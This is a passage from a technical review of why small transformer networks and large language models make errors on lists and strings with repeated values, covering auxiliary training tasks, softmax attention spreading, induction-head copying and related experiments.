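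Lee and colleagues used this design and traced how two of the extracted programs handle repeats. Neither sorts numbers, but both depend on counting copies. One has to replace each number in a list with how often it occurs, so [1, 5, 1, 2] becomes [2, 1, 2, 1]. Given seven 4s, it answers 6 at every position. The code shows that it counts all seven copies correctly but can't output a 7, because no training example had 7 as an answer and the list of possible answers stops at 6. Another network with the same design failed on 42 of 335,922 possible inputs, all with a value that occurred six or seven times. Since 6 was a possible answer, the missing 7 can't explain all of these errors.

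The other program lists each different value once, with the most frequent first. For [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4], it should write 4, 3, 1 but writes 4, 4, 1. One of its heads correctly counts four 4s. The program multiplies this count by a learned weight for each possible answer and adds the result to that answer's score. At the second output place, the scores are:

| Part of the score | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
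|---|---|---|
| Everything except this count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

Without this count, the correct answer, 3, would have scored slightly higher than 4. The count lowers the score of 3 much more than the score of 4, so the program writes 4 a second time.

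## How much does the share of ties in the training lists matter?

When a researcher fills training lists with independent random draws, the number of ties depends on the length of the lists. For n draws from the numbers 1 to 100, the chance of at least one tie is

1 − (100 · 99 · … · (101 − n)) / 100ⁿ

A given value is missing from the list with probability 0.99ⁿ, so the list has 100 · (1 − 0.99ⁿ) different values on average. The remaining entries are repeats.

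| List length | Lists with a tie | Different values | Output places that repeat the previous number | Average gap between different values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 4.9 | 2% | 17 |
| 10 | 37% | 9.6 | 4% | 9.5 |
| 20 | 87% | 18.2 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 39.5 | 21% | 2.5 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 63.4 | 37% | 1.6 |

When a network trains on short lists and is tested on long ones, more than the length changes, because the long lists also have more ties and their different values lie closer together.

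### Training on short lists

Awasthi and Gupta trained networks on lists of 2 to 20 numbers from this range and tested them on lists of up to 100. To imitate real data, where short examples are more common, they made 80 percent of the training lists 2 to 5 numbers long. Their main network had two layers and no position embeddings, and they proved that this design can in principle sort lists with repeats.

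By the formula above, about 15 percent of these training lists contain a tie, and nearly three-quarters of those come from the longer lists. That share was enough for the network to learn to handle ties at the training lengths, where it reached 100 percent sequence accuracy. A network that failed on every tie would have reached only about 85 percent.

The network also sorted many lists more than twice as long as any in training. With a larger training set, accuracy on lists of 50 values rose from 64 percent to almost 90 percent. Only about one in 3 million random lists of that length has no tie, so the network wrote repeated values correctly in these longer lists too.

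On lists of 100, however, accuracy stayed below 1 percent, even with a training set of 160 million lists or a network with 12 layers. Training always lasted 100,000 steps of 1,024 lists, so it included about 15 million lists with a tie regardless of the size of the training set. Larger sets only made those lists more varied.

One possible reason for the collapse is that long lists contain more copies of a single value. Some value occurs four or more times in about one in 4,000 of the training lists, but in 15 percent of lists of length 50 and 87 percent of lists of length 100. A network that failed on all of these lists and sorted all others correctly would score 85 percent at length 50, close to the real result, and 13 percent at length 100. The real network scored almost zero at length 100, so it must also have failed on lists without such values.

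### An auxiliary task and more ties

Awasthi and Gupta then trained the network on a second, simpler task alongside sorting. Given a list and one number from it, the network had to output that number's successor, the next number in sorted order. The two tasks shared all layers except the final one, and each got half of the training data. With the second task added, accuracy on lists of 100 rose to 52.4 percent.

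In a further experiment, they replaced a tenth of the training lists with lists that had many repeats. They made each of these lists as follows:

1. Choose a length ℓ in the usual way.
2. Draw ℓ/2 different numbers from 1 to 100.
3. Fill each of the ℓ places with an independent random draw from those numbers.

With both the auxiliary task and the added ties, the network sorted 92.6 percent of lists of 100 correctly. With the added ties alone, accuracy stayed close to zero:

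| Training | Ordinary lists | A tenth of lists redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting only | below 1% | close to 0% |
| Sorting and naming the successor | 52.4% | 92.6% |

Every redrawn list contains a tie, because it has more entries than available values. But some of the lists they replaced would have had ties anyway, so the share of lists with a tie rises only from 15 to 23 percent. The number of copies changes much more. These figures assume that ℓ/2 is rounded down for odd lengths:

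| | Ordinary training lists | A tenth of lists redrawn | Test lists of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists with a tie | 15% | 23% | nearly 100% |
| Lists with a value that occurs four or more times | 0.02% | 2% | 87% |
| Output places that repeat the previous number | 4% | 9% | 37% |

The network with the auxiliary task may therefore have improved because it saw more copies of a single value, and not because more of its lists contained a tie. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

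### How much of the gain comes from ties

The rise from 52.4 to 92.6 percent is the best available evidence that the share of ties matters. The improvement is larger than it looks because a list of 100 counts as correct only if all 100 places are correct. If errors were independent, the error rate would have fallen from about one in 155 places to about one in 1,300.

A change in the gaps between values is an unlikely explanation. Redrawing a list of 20 leaves it with about nine different values instead of 18, which roughly doubles the average gap. This makes the gaps less like those in the test lists of 100, where different values are on average only 1.6 apart.

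The added ties may also have changed the auxiliary task, in which the network has to find the successor of a given value. Awasthi and Gupta built the lists for this task in the same way as the sorting lists, so a tenth of them presumably had many repeats as well. The successor can be ambiguous when the value repeats. In the sorted list 5, 5, 7, for example, the successor of 5 could be either 5 or 7. Awasthi and Gupta don't specify which answer they counted as correct. Some of the gain could come from a better auxiliary task rather than from practice in sorting repeats.

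Chance could also have played a part, since Awasthi and Gupta give only one result for each type of training. Gatmiry and colleagues found that the random starting weights matter most when training lists are short. They trained 50 networks at each of several list lengths, with numbers from 1 to 256. At training lengths of 16 or more, every network that used its second attention layer also sorted much longer lists almost perfectly. At shorter lengths, some of these networks did far better than others, and the differences were greatest at length 4. Most of Awasthi and Gupta's training lists were about that length.

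The added ties could have reduced errors even without the auxiliary task, despite the near-zero result. A network that gets one place in ten wrong almost never sorts a list of 100 correctly, and one that gets one place in 20 wrong does so only 0.6 percent of the time, so even halving the errors could leave sequence accuracy almost unchanged. Edit distance would show such an improvement, but Awasthi and Gupta report that measure only for networks trained with the added ties.

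Something besides a shortage of ties also limited the network without the auxiliary task. In another experiment, Awasthi and Gupta gave each layer a multiplier that sharpens attention as lists get longer. They used 3 ln n, from their proof, but replaced the 3 with a number learned in training. Accuracy on lists of 100 rose from 0.0 to 45.2 percent without the auxiliary task, and from 52.4 to 64.8 percent with it. These networks apparently got no added ties, since the starting figures match those for the ordinary training lists. If so, the network without the auxiliary task learned to sort nearly half of the long lists with only the ties that random sampling provided.

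### Lists with a fixed number of copies

Awasthi and Gupta also tested their networks on the rep(i, r) lists, in which nearly every value appears r times. Half of the output places repeat the previous number in rep(100, 2), compared with 80 percent in rep(100, 5) and 37 percent in random lists of the same length. The network with the auxiliary task stayed accurate on all of these lists and did better than the network without it.

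The network's success on random lists therefore didn't depend on their mix of single values, pairs and triples. In rep(100, 5), every value occurs at least five times, which is very rare in the ordinary training lists. But both networks appear to have trained with the redrawn lists, where so many copies of a value are more common. The test shows the benefit of the auxiliary task, but showing the benefit of the added ties would require a network trained without the redrawn lists.

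### Why practice in counting did not help

A network has to write the right number of copies of each value, so training it to count seems an obvious way to improve it. Awasthi and Gupta tried two auxiliary tasks. In the counting task, the network had to name the rarer of two numbers, such as the 4 in 5, 5, 5, 4, 5. In the filling task, it had to finish copying a list of equal numbers. For example, given three 5s and then the first 5 of the copy, it had to write two more.

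Filling slightly improved accuracy on longer lists. Counting made accuracy worse than having no auxiliary task. Training on all three auxiliary tasks together gave mixed or negative results.

To explain the difference, Awasthi and Gupta conjecture that an auxiliary task helps most when it fits the method a network already tends to learn. They examined a two-layer network, trained without an auxiliary task, as it sorted 5, 17, 43, 78, 92. At the separator, the first attention layer roughly picked out the smallest number. When the current number was 43, the vector after the second attention layer pointed strongly towards both 43 and 78. The last feedforward layer then removed most of the 43, leaving 78 as the answer. The auxiliary task of naming the successor trains the same steps, and networks trained with it carried them out more accurately on long lists.

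This explains why the successor task helps, but not how the network handles ties. The five numbers in the example are all different, so removing the current number is always right. In a list with two 43s, the last feedforward layer would have to keep the 43 after the first copy and remove it after the second.

The explanation also doesn't account for the harm done by the counting task. Awasthi and Gupta still consider counting a useful ability for a sorting network and say its failure needs more study. Some features of the task could be responsible:

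- It compares two different numbers within one list, while sorting requires comparing copies of the same number before and after the separator.
- In half of its examples, both numbers occur equally often, so neither is the rarer one. If the expected answer in these cases was arbitrary, the network was partly training on noise.
- It took up half of the training data, leaving less for sorting. The filling task had the same cost, however, and still helped slightly.

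The filling task may not have taught counting either. If the loss covered only the missing copies and not the point where the network should stop, the network could succeed by always repeating the same number. The results therefore show that practice on these two tasks transferred poorly, but not that counting is unimportant for sorting.

*Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* (Awasthi, Gupta and Kumar, 2025) later replaced the search for suitable tasks with a theory that identifies auxiliary tasks for a given main task. Under stated assumptions, good performance on both guarantees success on longer inputs. Training with this method led to large improvements on tasks including sorting.

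### A filter that does nothing

Other programmers have added lists with repeats because they noticed errors on them. *minGPT*, by Andrej Karpathy, is a small implementation of GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT. Its demo from July 2022 trains a network with about 90,000 weights to sort six digits, each of them 0, 1 or 2. According to a comment in the code, the network seemed to struggle with lists that have many repeats, so the program tries to include more of them:

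1. Draw six random digits.
2. With probability one half, check how many different digits the list contains. If there are more than three, discard it and go back to line 1.
3. Otherwise, keep the list.

With only three possible digits, no list can contain more than three different ones, so the filter never discards anything. The demo as published therefore trains on ordinary random lists. The comment may refer to an earlier version with more digits.

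Even with ten digits, the filter would have less effect than the comment suggests. About 7 percent of random six-digit lists have three or fewer different digits. Because the program makes a new random choice after each discarded list, the filter would raise that share to about 13 percent, rather than to more than half. In general, this method can't double the share of lists with many repeats.

The demo's network nevertheless sorted all 5,000 test examples correctly. A list of six entries with three possible values always has at least three repeats, so every training list contained ties. The test was also easy, since there are only 729 possible inputs and 28 possible sorted outputs. The network could have learned nearly all the outputs from training lists that contained the same digits in other orders.

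Qi and Zhong also saw errors on lists with many repeated values, and they responded with a much larger change, a generator of harder lists. Neither their experiments nor the demo shows how accuracy changes as the share of ties gradually rises.

### Experiments with other rare inputs

No published study appears to have trained otherwise identical sorting networks on lists with different shares of ties. The closest recent experiments vary how often a network sees small gaps between values. Gatmiry and colleagues did this by changing the length of their training lists, none of which contained ties.

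On lists made up entirely of consecutive integers, networks that could sort without their second attention layer got 89 percent of the scored places right after training on lists of 32, and 100 percent after training on lists of 64. However, training on the longer lists made the networks worse at jumping across large gaps, which were rarer in those lists. Adding ties could have a similar drawback, because each place that repeats the previous number gives the network one less example of moving to a larger one. The result of 92.6 percent, with a tenth of the lists redrawn, shows no sign of this, but redrawing a much higher share might be harmful.

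A network doesn't always fail on a list just because such lists are rare in training. The networks that used their second attention layer sorted 32 consecutive integers perfectly, even though such a list had practically no chance of appearing in training. However, they had seen shorter runs of neighbouring numbers.

*Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports similar failures in a transformer that sorts four numbers between 0 and 9999. It sorted random lists perfectly. When the numbers shared their first three digits, which happens in about one random list in a billion, its accuracy at comparing the fourth digit stalled at around 70 percent. When the four numbers had one, two, three and four digits, which happens in about one random list in 57,000, accuracy stayed below 10 percent. The remedy was to include more lists with close numbers and with numbers of different lengths in the training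 set.

A similar method could control the share of ties. For some of their training sets, Urdshals and Urdshals built each sorted list by drawing the gaps between neighbours from a fixed range, such as 2 to 8. Allowing a gap of zero with a chosen probability would add ties without changing how the other gaps are drawn. But their procedure discards lists with values above 50, and lists with more ties are less likely to exceed that limit. The final share of ties would therefore be higher than the chosen probability, so a researcher would have to measure it in the finished training set.

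## Is the fault a missing count or imprecise attention?

Suppose a network sorts [8, 8, 9, 9] as 8, 9, 9, 9. One possible cause is that the network doesn't track the remaining count, so it can't determine that another 8 is due. Another is that the network has the information it needs but attends too much to the 9s and too little to the remaining 8. Both causes would produce the same output. Researchers can separate them with a task in which values repeat but the number of copies doesn't matter.

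### Finding the smallest number

The smallest number in [4, 7, 7, 9] is 4, no matter how many 7s the list contains. Gatmiry and colleagues trained two-layer networks without position embeddings to find the smallest of 16 numbers drawn from 1 to 4096, with repeats allowed. Errors on this task can't come from miscounting copies, because it doesn't require counting.

As in sorting, some networks came to depend on their second attention layer (two-stage networks) and others did not (single-stage networks). Both kinds were accurate on lists of 16, but the single-stage networks were less robust to duplicates, while the two-stage networks got worse when many values lay close to the minimum. Gatmiry and colleagues give no accuracy figures for the lists with duplicates, so we don't know how much less robust the single-stage networks were.

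On longer lists, the single-stage networks did better than the two-stage ones, the reverse of the result for sorting. In a random list of 16, the two smallest numbers differ by about 240 on average, but in a list of 256 they differ by only about 16. Repeats of the second-smallest number remain fairly rare, occurring in about 0.4 percent of lists of 16 and 6 percent of lists of 256. Longer lists therefore expose the weakness of the two-stage networks much more than that of the single-stage ones, which helps to explain the result.

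### How many copies tip the balance

Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that duplicates could be hard even without counting, because of the ln n condition mentioned earlier. If the smallest number has the attention score a₁ and each of n copies of a rival has the score a₂, the smallest number gets more attention than all the copies together only if

e^a₁ > n · e^a₂

Dividing by e^a₂ and taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

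a₁ − a₂ > ln n

For any given lead in the attention score, there is thus a number of copies that tips the balance:

| Lead in attention score | e^lead | Copy that tips the balance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3rd |
| 2 | 7.4 | 8th |
| 3 | 20.1 | 21st |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55th |

With a lead of 3, the right number gets 50.1 percent of the attention against 20 copies of the rival, but only 48.9 percent against 21. Extra copies of the right number increase its share.

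Gatmiry and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and don't report the scores that would test it. Half of the attention is also not an exact threshold for a correct answer. Feedforward layers might recover the right number from 45 percent of the attention or miss it with 55 percent.

The lead has been measured for a similar task. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer networks to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, with repeats allowed. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 percent of all possible lists. Their attention score rose by about 1.24 each time the value rose by 1, so a number got about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one lower.

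That lead is just large enough for lists of four. In [9, 8, 8, 8], the 9 gets 53 percent of the attention. Four 8s would together outweigh it, but a list of four has room for only three beside the 9. The training lists put little pressure on the networks to increase this lead. Only 252 of the 16.8 million possible lists consist of a maximum and three copies of the number just below it, so the 384,000 lists used to train each network would include about six of them.

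If the score keeps rising at the same rate, a maximum can outweigh many more copies of a number further below it: 3 copies of a number one below, 11 of a number two below, and 40 of a number three below. If the fault were in counting, there would be no reason to expect this pattern.

Gross and colleagues also show why lists with repeats are a demanding test of attention. In the list [10, 20, 30, 15], the 10 and the 20 both draw attention away from the 30. Their combined effect lies between that of two 10s and that of two 20s, so either [10, 10, 30, 15] or [20, 20, 30, 15] must be at least as hard as the original. The researchers' proof method therefore checks only lists with at most three different values: the maximum, the last number, and copies of one other number. It guarantees an accuracy on all lists of 95.3 percent on average, somewhat below the true figure.

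### Longer lists spread attention

A larger lead only postpones the problem. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that softmax attention must spread out as a list grows. If D is the difference between the highest and the lowest attention score, then no entry in a list of n can get a larger share than

e^D / n

In a transformer with a fixed vocabulary, D can't exceed some limit, however long the list is. Every entry's share therefore shrinks towards zero.

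To show that this causes errors, Veličković and colleagues consider a list with one large number and n − 1 copies of a smaller one. When n is big enough, the large number's share of the attention falls below the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The attention head then produces the same output as for a list of only the smaller number. The two lists have different maxima, so the network gets at least one of them wrong.

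For sorting, this limit concerns repeated values in particular, since only a list with ties can be longer than the vocabulary.

Veličković and colleagues also ran an experiment in which ties play no part. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and belonged to one of ten classes. A network with one attention head had to name the class of the item with the highest priority. It trained on sets of 5 to 16 items. The table shows its accuracy on larger sets, with ordinary softmax and with a version that sharpens attention during testing:

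| Items | Ordinary softmax | Sharpened softmax |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

With ten classes, random guessing would give about 10 percent. Sharpening helped only slightly, which suggests that spreading was not the only problem.

### Spread-out attention and wrongly ordered scores

Attention can be imprecise in two ways. The right number may have the highest score but get too small a share of the attention, or a wrong number may have the highest score. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, distinguished these faults by changing the temperature, a number by which softmax divides every score. As the temperature falls towards zero, the number with the highest score gets nearly all the attention. This corrects the first fault, however many other numbers there are, but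 not the second, because changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the scores.

Mohsenvand repeated the experiment on priorities with networks of different designs and then tested the trained weights at zero temperature. One design compares the priorities directly inside the attention layer. It was right on 42 percent of sets of 4,096 items at normal temperature, and on at least 99.96 percent at zero temperature with the same weights. These networks had learned the right comparisons, and their errors at normal temperature came from attention spreading.

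For a network with ordinary softmax attention, zero temperature gave only 36.3 percent. Its scores rose with priority within each class, but some classes had slightly higher scores than others, by amounts equivalent to between 1.9 and 6.0 thousandths of the priority range. In a set of 16 items, neighbouring priorities are about 59 thousandths apart on average, so these offsets seldom matter. In a set of 4,096, neighbouring priorities are only about a quarter of a thousandth apart, so an item from a higher-scoring class can easily score above the item with the highest priority.

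Sorting networks face the same two problems when values are close together. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, give one formula that covers both many copies of a rival and a few close neighbours. Let N(t) be the number of entries whose score is within t of the highest, including the highest itself. The sharpness that attention needs is roughly the largest value of

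ln N(t) / t

over all positive t. They prove that attention fails to separate the top scores if the factor that multiplies all scores is far below this value, and concentrates on the highest if the factor is far above it. The result holds for very long lists, so for short ones it is only a guide.

The formula gives ln 21 / 3, or about 1.0, for 20 copies of a rival scoring 3 below the highest. It gives ln 2 / 0.5, or about 1.4, for a single rival only 0.5 below. One close rival can therefore require sharper attention than 20 copies of a more distant one.

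Sharpening attention cannot separate entries that tie for the highest score. In sorting, this does no harm if the tied entries are copies of the same number, because the head copies the right value whichever of them it attends to.

### Sorting failures without ties

The errors that the single-stage sorting networks of Gatmiry and colleagues made on runs of consecutive integers seem to come from imprecise attention. A run contains each number once, so the network always has to move on after writing a number, and errors on these runs can't be counting faults. The networks' per-number accuracy on runs of 32 was 89 percent. If the errors were independent, they would sort fewer than 3 percent of such runs without a mistake.

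A single small gap doesn't seem to be enough to cause the failure. In another test, Gatmiry and colleagues scored only the step from one number to the next larger one, and all the networks handled gaps below 16 perfectly. A run of consecutive integers is harder because it has many close candidates at once. On lists eight times as long as those in training, an average of 8.7 positions each got more than 4 percent of the attention in the single-stage networks, compared with 3.1 in the first layer of the two-stage networks.

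Large gaps caused a different failure. Each network handled gaps up to a certain size and failed abruptly beyond it. Two-stage networks typically handled larger gaps than single-stage networks trained at the same length.

Two changes to the networks removed the failure on longer lists. One was adding a second layer, provided that the network used it and the training lists were long enough. The other was adding a second attention head. With two heads per layer and an embedding size of 64, every network was single-stage, yet all of them sorted much longer lists. One-layer networks with two heads also succeeded.

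The second head's success is further evidence against a counting fault. The earlier proof with two sequences showed that a single attention layer without position information can't count remaining copies on lists of varying length, however many heads it has. The extra head must have helped in another way, most likely by making attention more precise.

Imprecise attention can even produce extra copies of a number. In *Neural Execution Engines* (2020), Yan, Swersky and colleagues trained transformers to imitate selection sort on lists of up to eight numbers. Most of the errors were numbers slightly too large or too small. On lists longer than those in training, attention was sharp for the first few outputs and then blurred, and the network often wrote the same number repeatedly. This repetition began where attention blurred, although the output looks like a failure to count.

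Yan and colleagues solved the problem by hiding each entry from attention once the network had written it. The new network sorted lists of up to 100 numbers without error after training on lists of up to eight. This doesn't show which fault the original network had, because hiding entries would fix either one. It leaves fewer entries for attention to distinguish between. It also makes counting unnecessary, because after the network writes one 2 from [2, 2, 5], the other 2 is still visible and is the smallest entry left.

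### Comparisons that would separate the causes

A tester could compare [1, 1, 9, 9] with [8, 8, 9, 9]. Both lists contain two pairs, so they make the same demands on counting, but 8 and 9 are much closer together than 1 and 9. If the network doesn't track copies, it should lose the second copy of the smaller number in both lists. If its attention is imprecise, it should do better on the list with the wide gap. The table adds three more tests:

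| Test | Prediction for a missing count | Prediction for imprecise attention |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 9, 9] against [8, 8, 9, 9] | the same error in both | more errors on [8, 8, 9, 9] |
| First output for [1, 2, 9, 9] against [1, 2, 2, 2] | 1 in both cases | more errors on [1, 2, 2, 2] |
| [6, 7, 8, 9] | no error | errors are possible |
| [8, 8, 9, 9] at a lower temperature | still an error | fewer errors if the scores are in the right order |

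The second test looks only at the first output place of a sorting network, where the task is to find the minimum. The network hasn't written anything yet, so it doesn't need a count. In a list of ten numbers, a rival can have at most nine copies, so a lead in attention score above ln 9, or about 2.2, outweighs them. Longer lists allow more copies of the 2. If the explanation by Gatmiry and colleagues is right, errors should become common at roughly the number of copies that the lead predicts.

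But a wide gap isn't always easy. Qi and Zhong's network trained on different numbers might keep writing 1 when sorting [1, 1, 9, 9], just as it might keep writing 0 in the earlier example of nine 0s and a 14. A tester should first check whether the network can make the same jump on lists without ties and, if it can't, use a smaller gap such as the one in [6, 6, 9, 9].

The type of error also matters. A network that follows the rank rule tracks copies by how it divides its attention, so in such a network a missing count and imprecise attention overlap. At the places next to the switch in [1, 1, 9, 9], the closest competitors to the right answers are 2 and 8, which aren't in the list. In [8, 8, 9, 9], the closest competitor is the other number in the list, so the same imprecision would produce a wrong number of copies. The causal network made both kinds of error, writing an 8 in a list of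 1s and 9s and an extra 8 in a list of 8s and 9s. A tester who saw only that both lists failed, and not the outputs, might conclude that the network can't count.

Lowering the temperature can also be misleading. A network that uses the rank rule needs to spread its attention evenly over many entries, so sharper attention would ruin its calculation. A fall in accuracy would therefore suggest that the network depends on broad attention, not that its scores are in the wrong order.

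A more selective change cancels only the extra weight of the copies. If a number occurs m times, subtracting ln m from the score of each copy gives the copies together the same weight that one copy had before. Park (2026), in *Beyond Multiplicity Correction*, analysed this correction in a mathematical model in which one relevant item competes with groups of similar ones. The correction removes the advantage of larger groups, but when the scores within a group differ slightly, one of its items can still outscore the relevant item. Averaging the scores within each group first reduces this problem.

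In minimum-finding, the correction should repair errors caused by many copies of one competing number, but not errors caused by many different numbers close to the minimum. In sorting, it is safest at the first output position, because at later positions the network may need the copies' extra weight to compute how many copies remain.

Two sequences can test counting alone if they have the same tokens and the same last number but different remaining counts, like those in the earlier proof. Without position embeddings, the tokens then compete for the last number's first-layer attention in the same way in both sequences. A two-layer network that answers both correctly must have used information about which copies it has already written. If it gives the same answer to both, even when the other numbers are far away, sharper attention is unlikely to help.

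## Do copying networks and large language models also fail on repeats?

Copying a string does not require comparing values, but repeated tokens also cause errors in this task. Small transformers can learn to copy strings longer than those in training if all the tokens are different, but often fail when tokens repeat. Large language models have copied short strings with repeats almost perfectly but made errors on longer ones. These errors usually have a different cause from those in sorting.

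### Copying by lookup

A network can copy a string without keeping track of its position. It finds the input token that matches the one it has just written, then writes the token that follows. For the input A B C D, after writing A, it finds A in the input and writes B.

This takes two attention layers. In the first, a head adds information about the previous token to each position, so the vector at B also shows that an A came before it. In the second, an *induction head* attends from the current token to the position just after an earlier occurrence of that token, and copies the token there. *Born a Transformer* (Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that language models copy strings with no repeated tokens this way, and found that accuracy collapsed when the induction heads were removed.

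The string A B A C breaks the method, because one A comes before a B and the other before a C:

| Lookup rule | Output for A B A C |
|---|---|
| Use the first A | A, B, A, B, A, B and so on |
| Use the last A | A, C |
| Match the last two tokens | A, B, A, C |

With the first rule, the network never reaches the C. With the second, it skips the middle of the string and stops, because nothing follows the C. Matching two tokens works because "B A" occurs only once, and the network can recognize the first A by its place at the start.

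In A B A B A C, however, both "B A" and "A B A" occur twice, so the network has to match four tokens. No fixed number is enough for every string. A network that matches n tokens will fail on a run of n + 1 equal tokens followed by a different one, because the same n tokens occur twice in the run and the next token differs.

### Copying longer strings than in training

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that transformers trained to copy up to 40 different tokens copied strings of 50 perfectly. When the strings contained only two possible tokens, such as a b a b a, the networks failed on strings longer than those they were trained on. Matching a few more tokens would hardly have helped, because in a random string of 50 tokens with two possible values, about 32 pairs of positions have the same five-token pattern.

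That comparison changes the size of the vocabulary as well as the number of repeats. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, used random strings of 26 letters, in which single letters repeat often but long patterns seldom do. They proved that a two-layer transformer can copy by matching n tokens, with an error rate below the chance that some n-token pattern occurs twice. For a random string of length L with D possible tokens, that chance is less than

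L² / Dⁿ

With 26 letters, this gives the following upper limits on the error rate:

| String length | Matching 3 letters | Matching 4 letters | Matching 5 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14% | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| 300 | no useful limit | 20% | 0.8% |
| 1,000 | no useful limit | no useful limit | 8% |

The best network they trained, with about 160 million weights, copied strings of up to 1,000 letters almost perfectly after training on strings of at most 50. Some of its heads could attend only to the last few tokens, while others could attend to the whole string but had no position information. This design suits a network that looks up short patterns.

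Jelassi and colleagues replaced part of each test string with a copy of another part to find out how many letters the network matched. Duplicates of up to four letters made little difference. Accuracy began to fall at five letters, and overall the network performed about as well as a program that looks up five letters. The network therefore handled repeated letters well and had trouble only when a longer sequence was repeated.

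Another remedy is to give every token a unique marker, so that A B A C becomes 1 A 2 B 3 A 4 C. The network can then look up the marker, which never repeats. Zhou and colleagues added such markers to addition problems, where the network has to find matching digits in two long numbers. When the answer's digits were written in reverse order, most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could add 50-digit numbers.

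### Losing the place or losing the count

A network copying A B A C has to track which A it has reached, because B follows the first and C follows the second. A sorting network needs only the number of copies left to output, because copies of a value are interchangeable. Failing on repeats therefore means losing track of the position in copying and of the count in sorting. In a run such as A A A B, these are the same mistake, because the number of As already copied gives the position in the run.

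A proof in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* helps to separate the two problems. The paper defines a class of tasks on which transformers trained in an idealized way are guaranteed to succeed at longer lengths. Suppose Alice has the first half of a sequence and Bob has the second, each N tokens long. For any task in the class, Alice can send Bob a message whose length grows only with log N, and Bob can then work out everything the transformer computes in the second half.

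Copying an arbitrary string doesn't meet this condition. If there are two possible tokens, Alice has to send N bits, one for each token in the string, because Bob can't reconstruct the string from less. The class therefore includes copying only when all the tokens are different. The experiments agreed with the theory. Networks trained on strings of up to 50 tokens could copy strings of 101 to 150 tokens when all the tokens were different, but had difficulty when tokens repeated.

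Sorting with ties passes Alice and Bob's test if the vocabulary is fixed. Alice only has to send the number of copies of each value, and each of these numbers takes about log N bits. Passing the test isn't enough to place a task in the class, but a program in C-RASP is. This is a small language, related to RASP, whose programs count tokens, add and subtract the counts, and compare the results. The paper studies sorting without repeats, but a program for lists with ties is short:

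1. For each value, count its copies before the separator and its copies after it.
2. Write the smallest value that has more copies before the separator than after it.

This is selection sort, and it uses no position information beyond the order of the tokens. The paper's theorem implies that idealized training on long enough lists would produce a network that also sorts longer lists with ties. The theorem doesn't specify how long the training lists must be, so it is consistent with the failure of Awasthi and Gupta's network on lists of length 100 after training on lists of length up to 20.

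Later work has extended C-RASP. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) describes it as the standard formalism for this kind of transformer and uses a variant that covers growing vocabularies, which are needed for longer strings without repeats. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account its authors know of and adds results for compressed strings, in which exponents replace repeated stretches.

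### Copying by large language models

Language models have many more layers than these small networks, and their training texts are full of repeated words. Veitsman and colleagues tested whether these differences overcome the difficulty. They used Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen2.5 with 7 and 32 billion. The models saw five worked examples and then had to copy random strings of 10 to 50 letters and digits. They copied from left to right almost perfectly, with or without repeats.

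The researchers then used 1,500 paragraphs of imitation Latin, each about 500 tokens long. To make patterns repeat, they shuffled the words, duplicated some, and repeated some sentences up to four times. All the models made mistakes. In one example, the paragraph ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop. The model wrote those two words but continued with "velit neque", because "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph. It then wrote the last sentence a second time. The model had jumped to an earlier copy of the same word, as we would expect if it copies by lookup.

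Veitsman and colleagues called a token ambiguous if it was followed by different tokens in different places in the paragraph. Almost all mistakes began at an ambiguous token. This fits the lookup explanation, but some of the pattern would arise by chance because ambiguous tokens are common. About 32 of the 72 different tokens in a typical paragraph were ambiguous, and they filled an even larger share of the positions because each had to occur at least twice.

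Having different tokens follow the same token also can't be enough to cause a mistake. With the same prompts, even the smaller models copied 500 passages from recent research papers without errors, although such passages contain many words, such as "the", that come before different words in different places. The models must have used more than one preceding token, and the imitation Latin probably caused trouble because longer patterns repeated too. The study doesn't report how long a repeated pattern had to be to cause errors.

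A simpler test in the same study isolates the choice in A B A C. The model receives a string and a token that occurs in it several times, and must output the token that follows either the first or the last occurrence. The theory predicts that a network can learn the first-occurrence task for longer strings, but not the last-occurrence task. The causal mask helps explain the difference because it prevents each position from attending to later ones. The network can therefore mark the first copy by checking for earlier copies, but it can't check at any copy whether another will follow.

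The pretrained models did poorly on both versions. Veitsman and colleagues then trained GPT-2, an older language model with 1.5 billion weights, on each task separately. They trained it on strings of up to 100 tokens and tested it on strings of 101 to 200. Accuracy was perfect for the first occurrence and for copying strings without repeats, but fell for the last occurrence and for copying strings with repeats. The extra training removed the weakness that came from pretraining, but not the one the theory predicted.

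Only one pretrained model went through this extra training, so the result may not hold for others. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that SmolLM-360M, a much smaller but newer language model, generalized strongly to longer strings in copying tasks.

### Long runs of one token

Copying requires counting when the input contains a run of equal tokens. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a sequence of 1s that ended in a single 0. The model began to wrongly answer 1 when the sequence reached about 300 digits. It did better when the 0 came first, when the prompt warned that the answer might not be 1, or when 1s and 0s alternated.

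They also asked Gemini to count the 1s in a run. Errors grew quickly as the run got longer, and the most common answer was 100, which suggests the model was estimating rather than counting.

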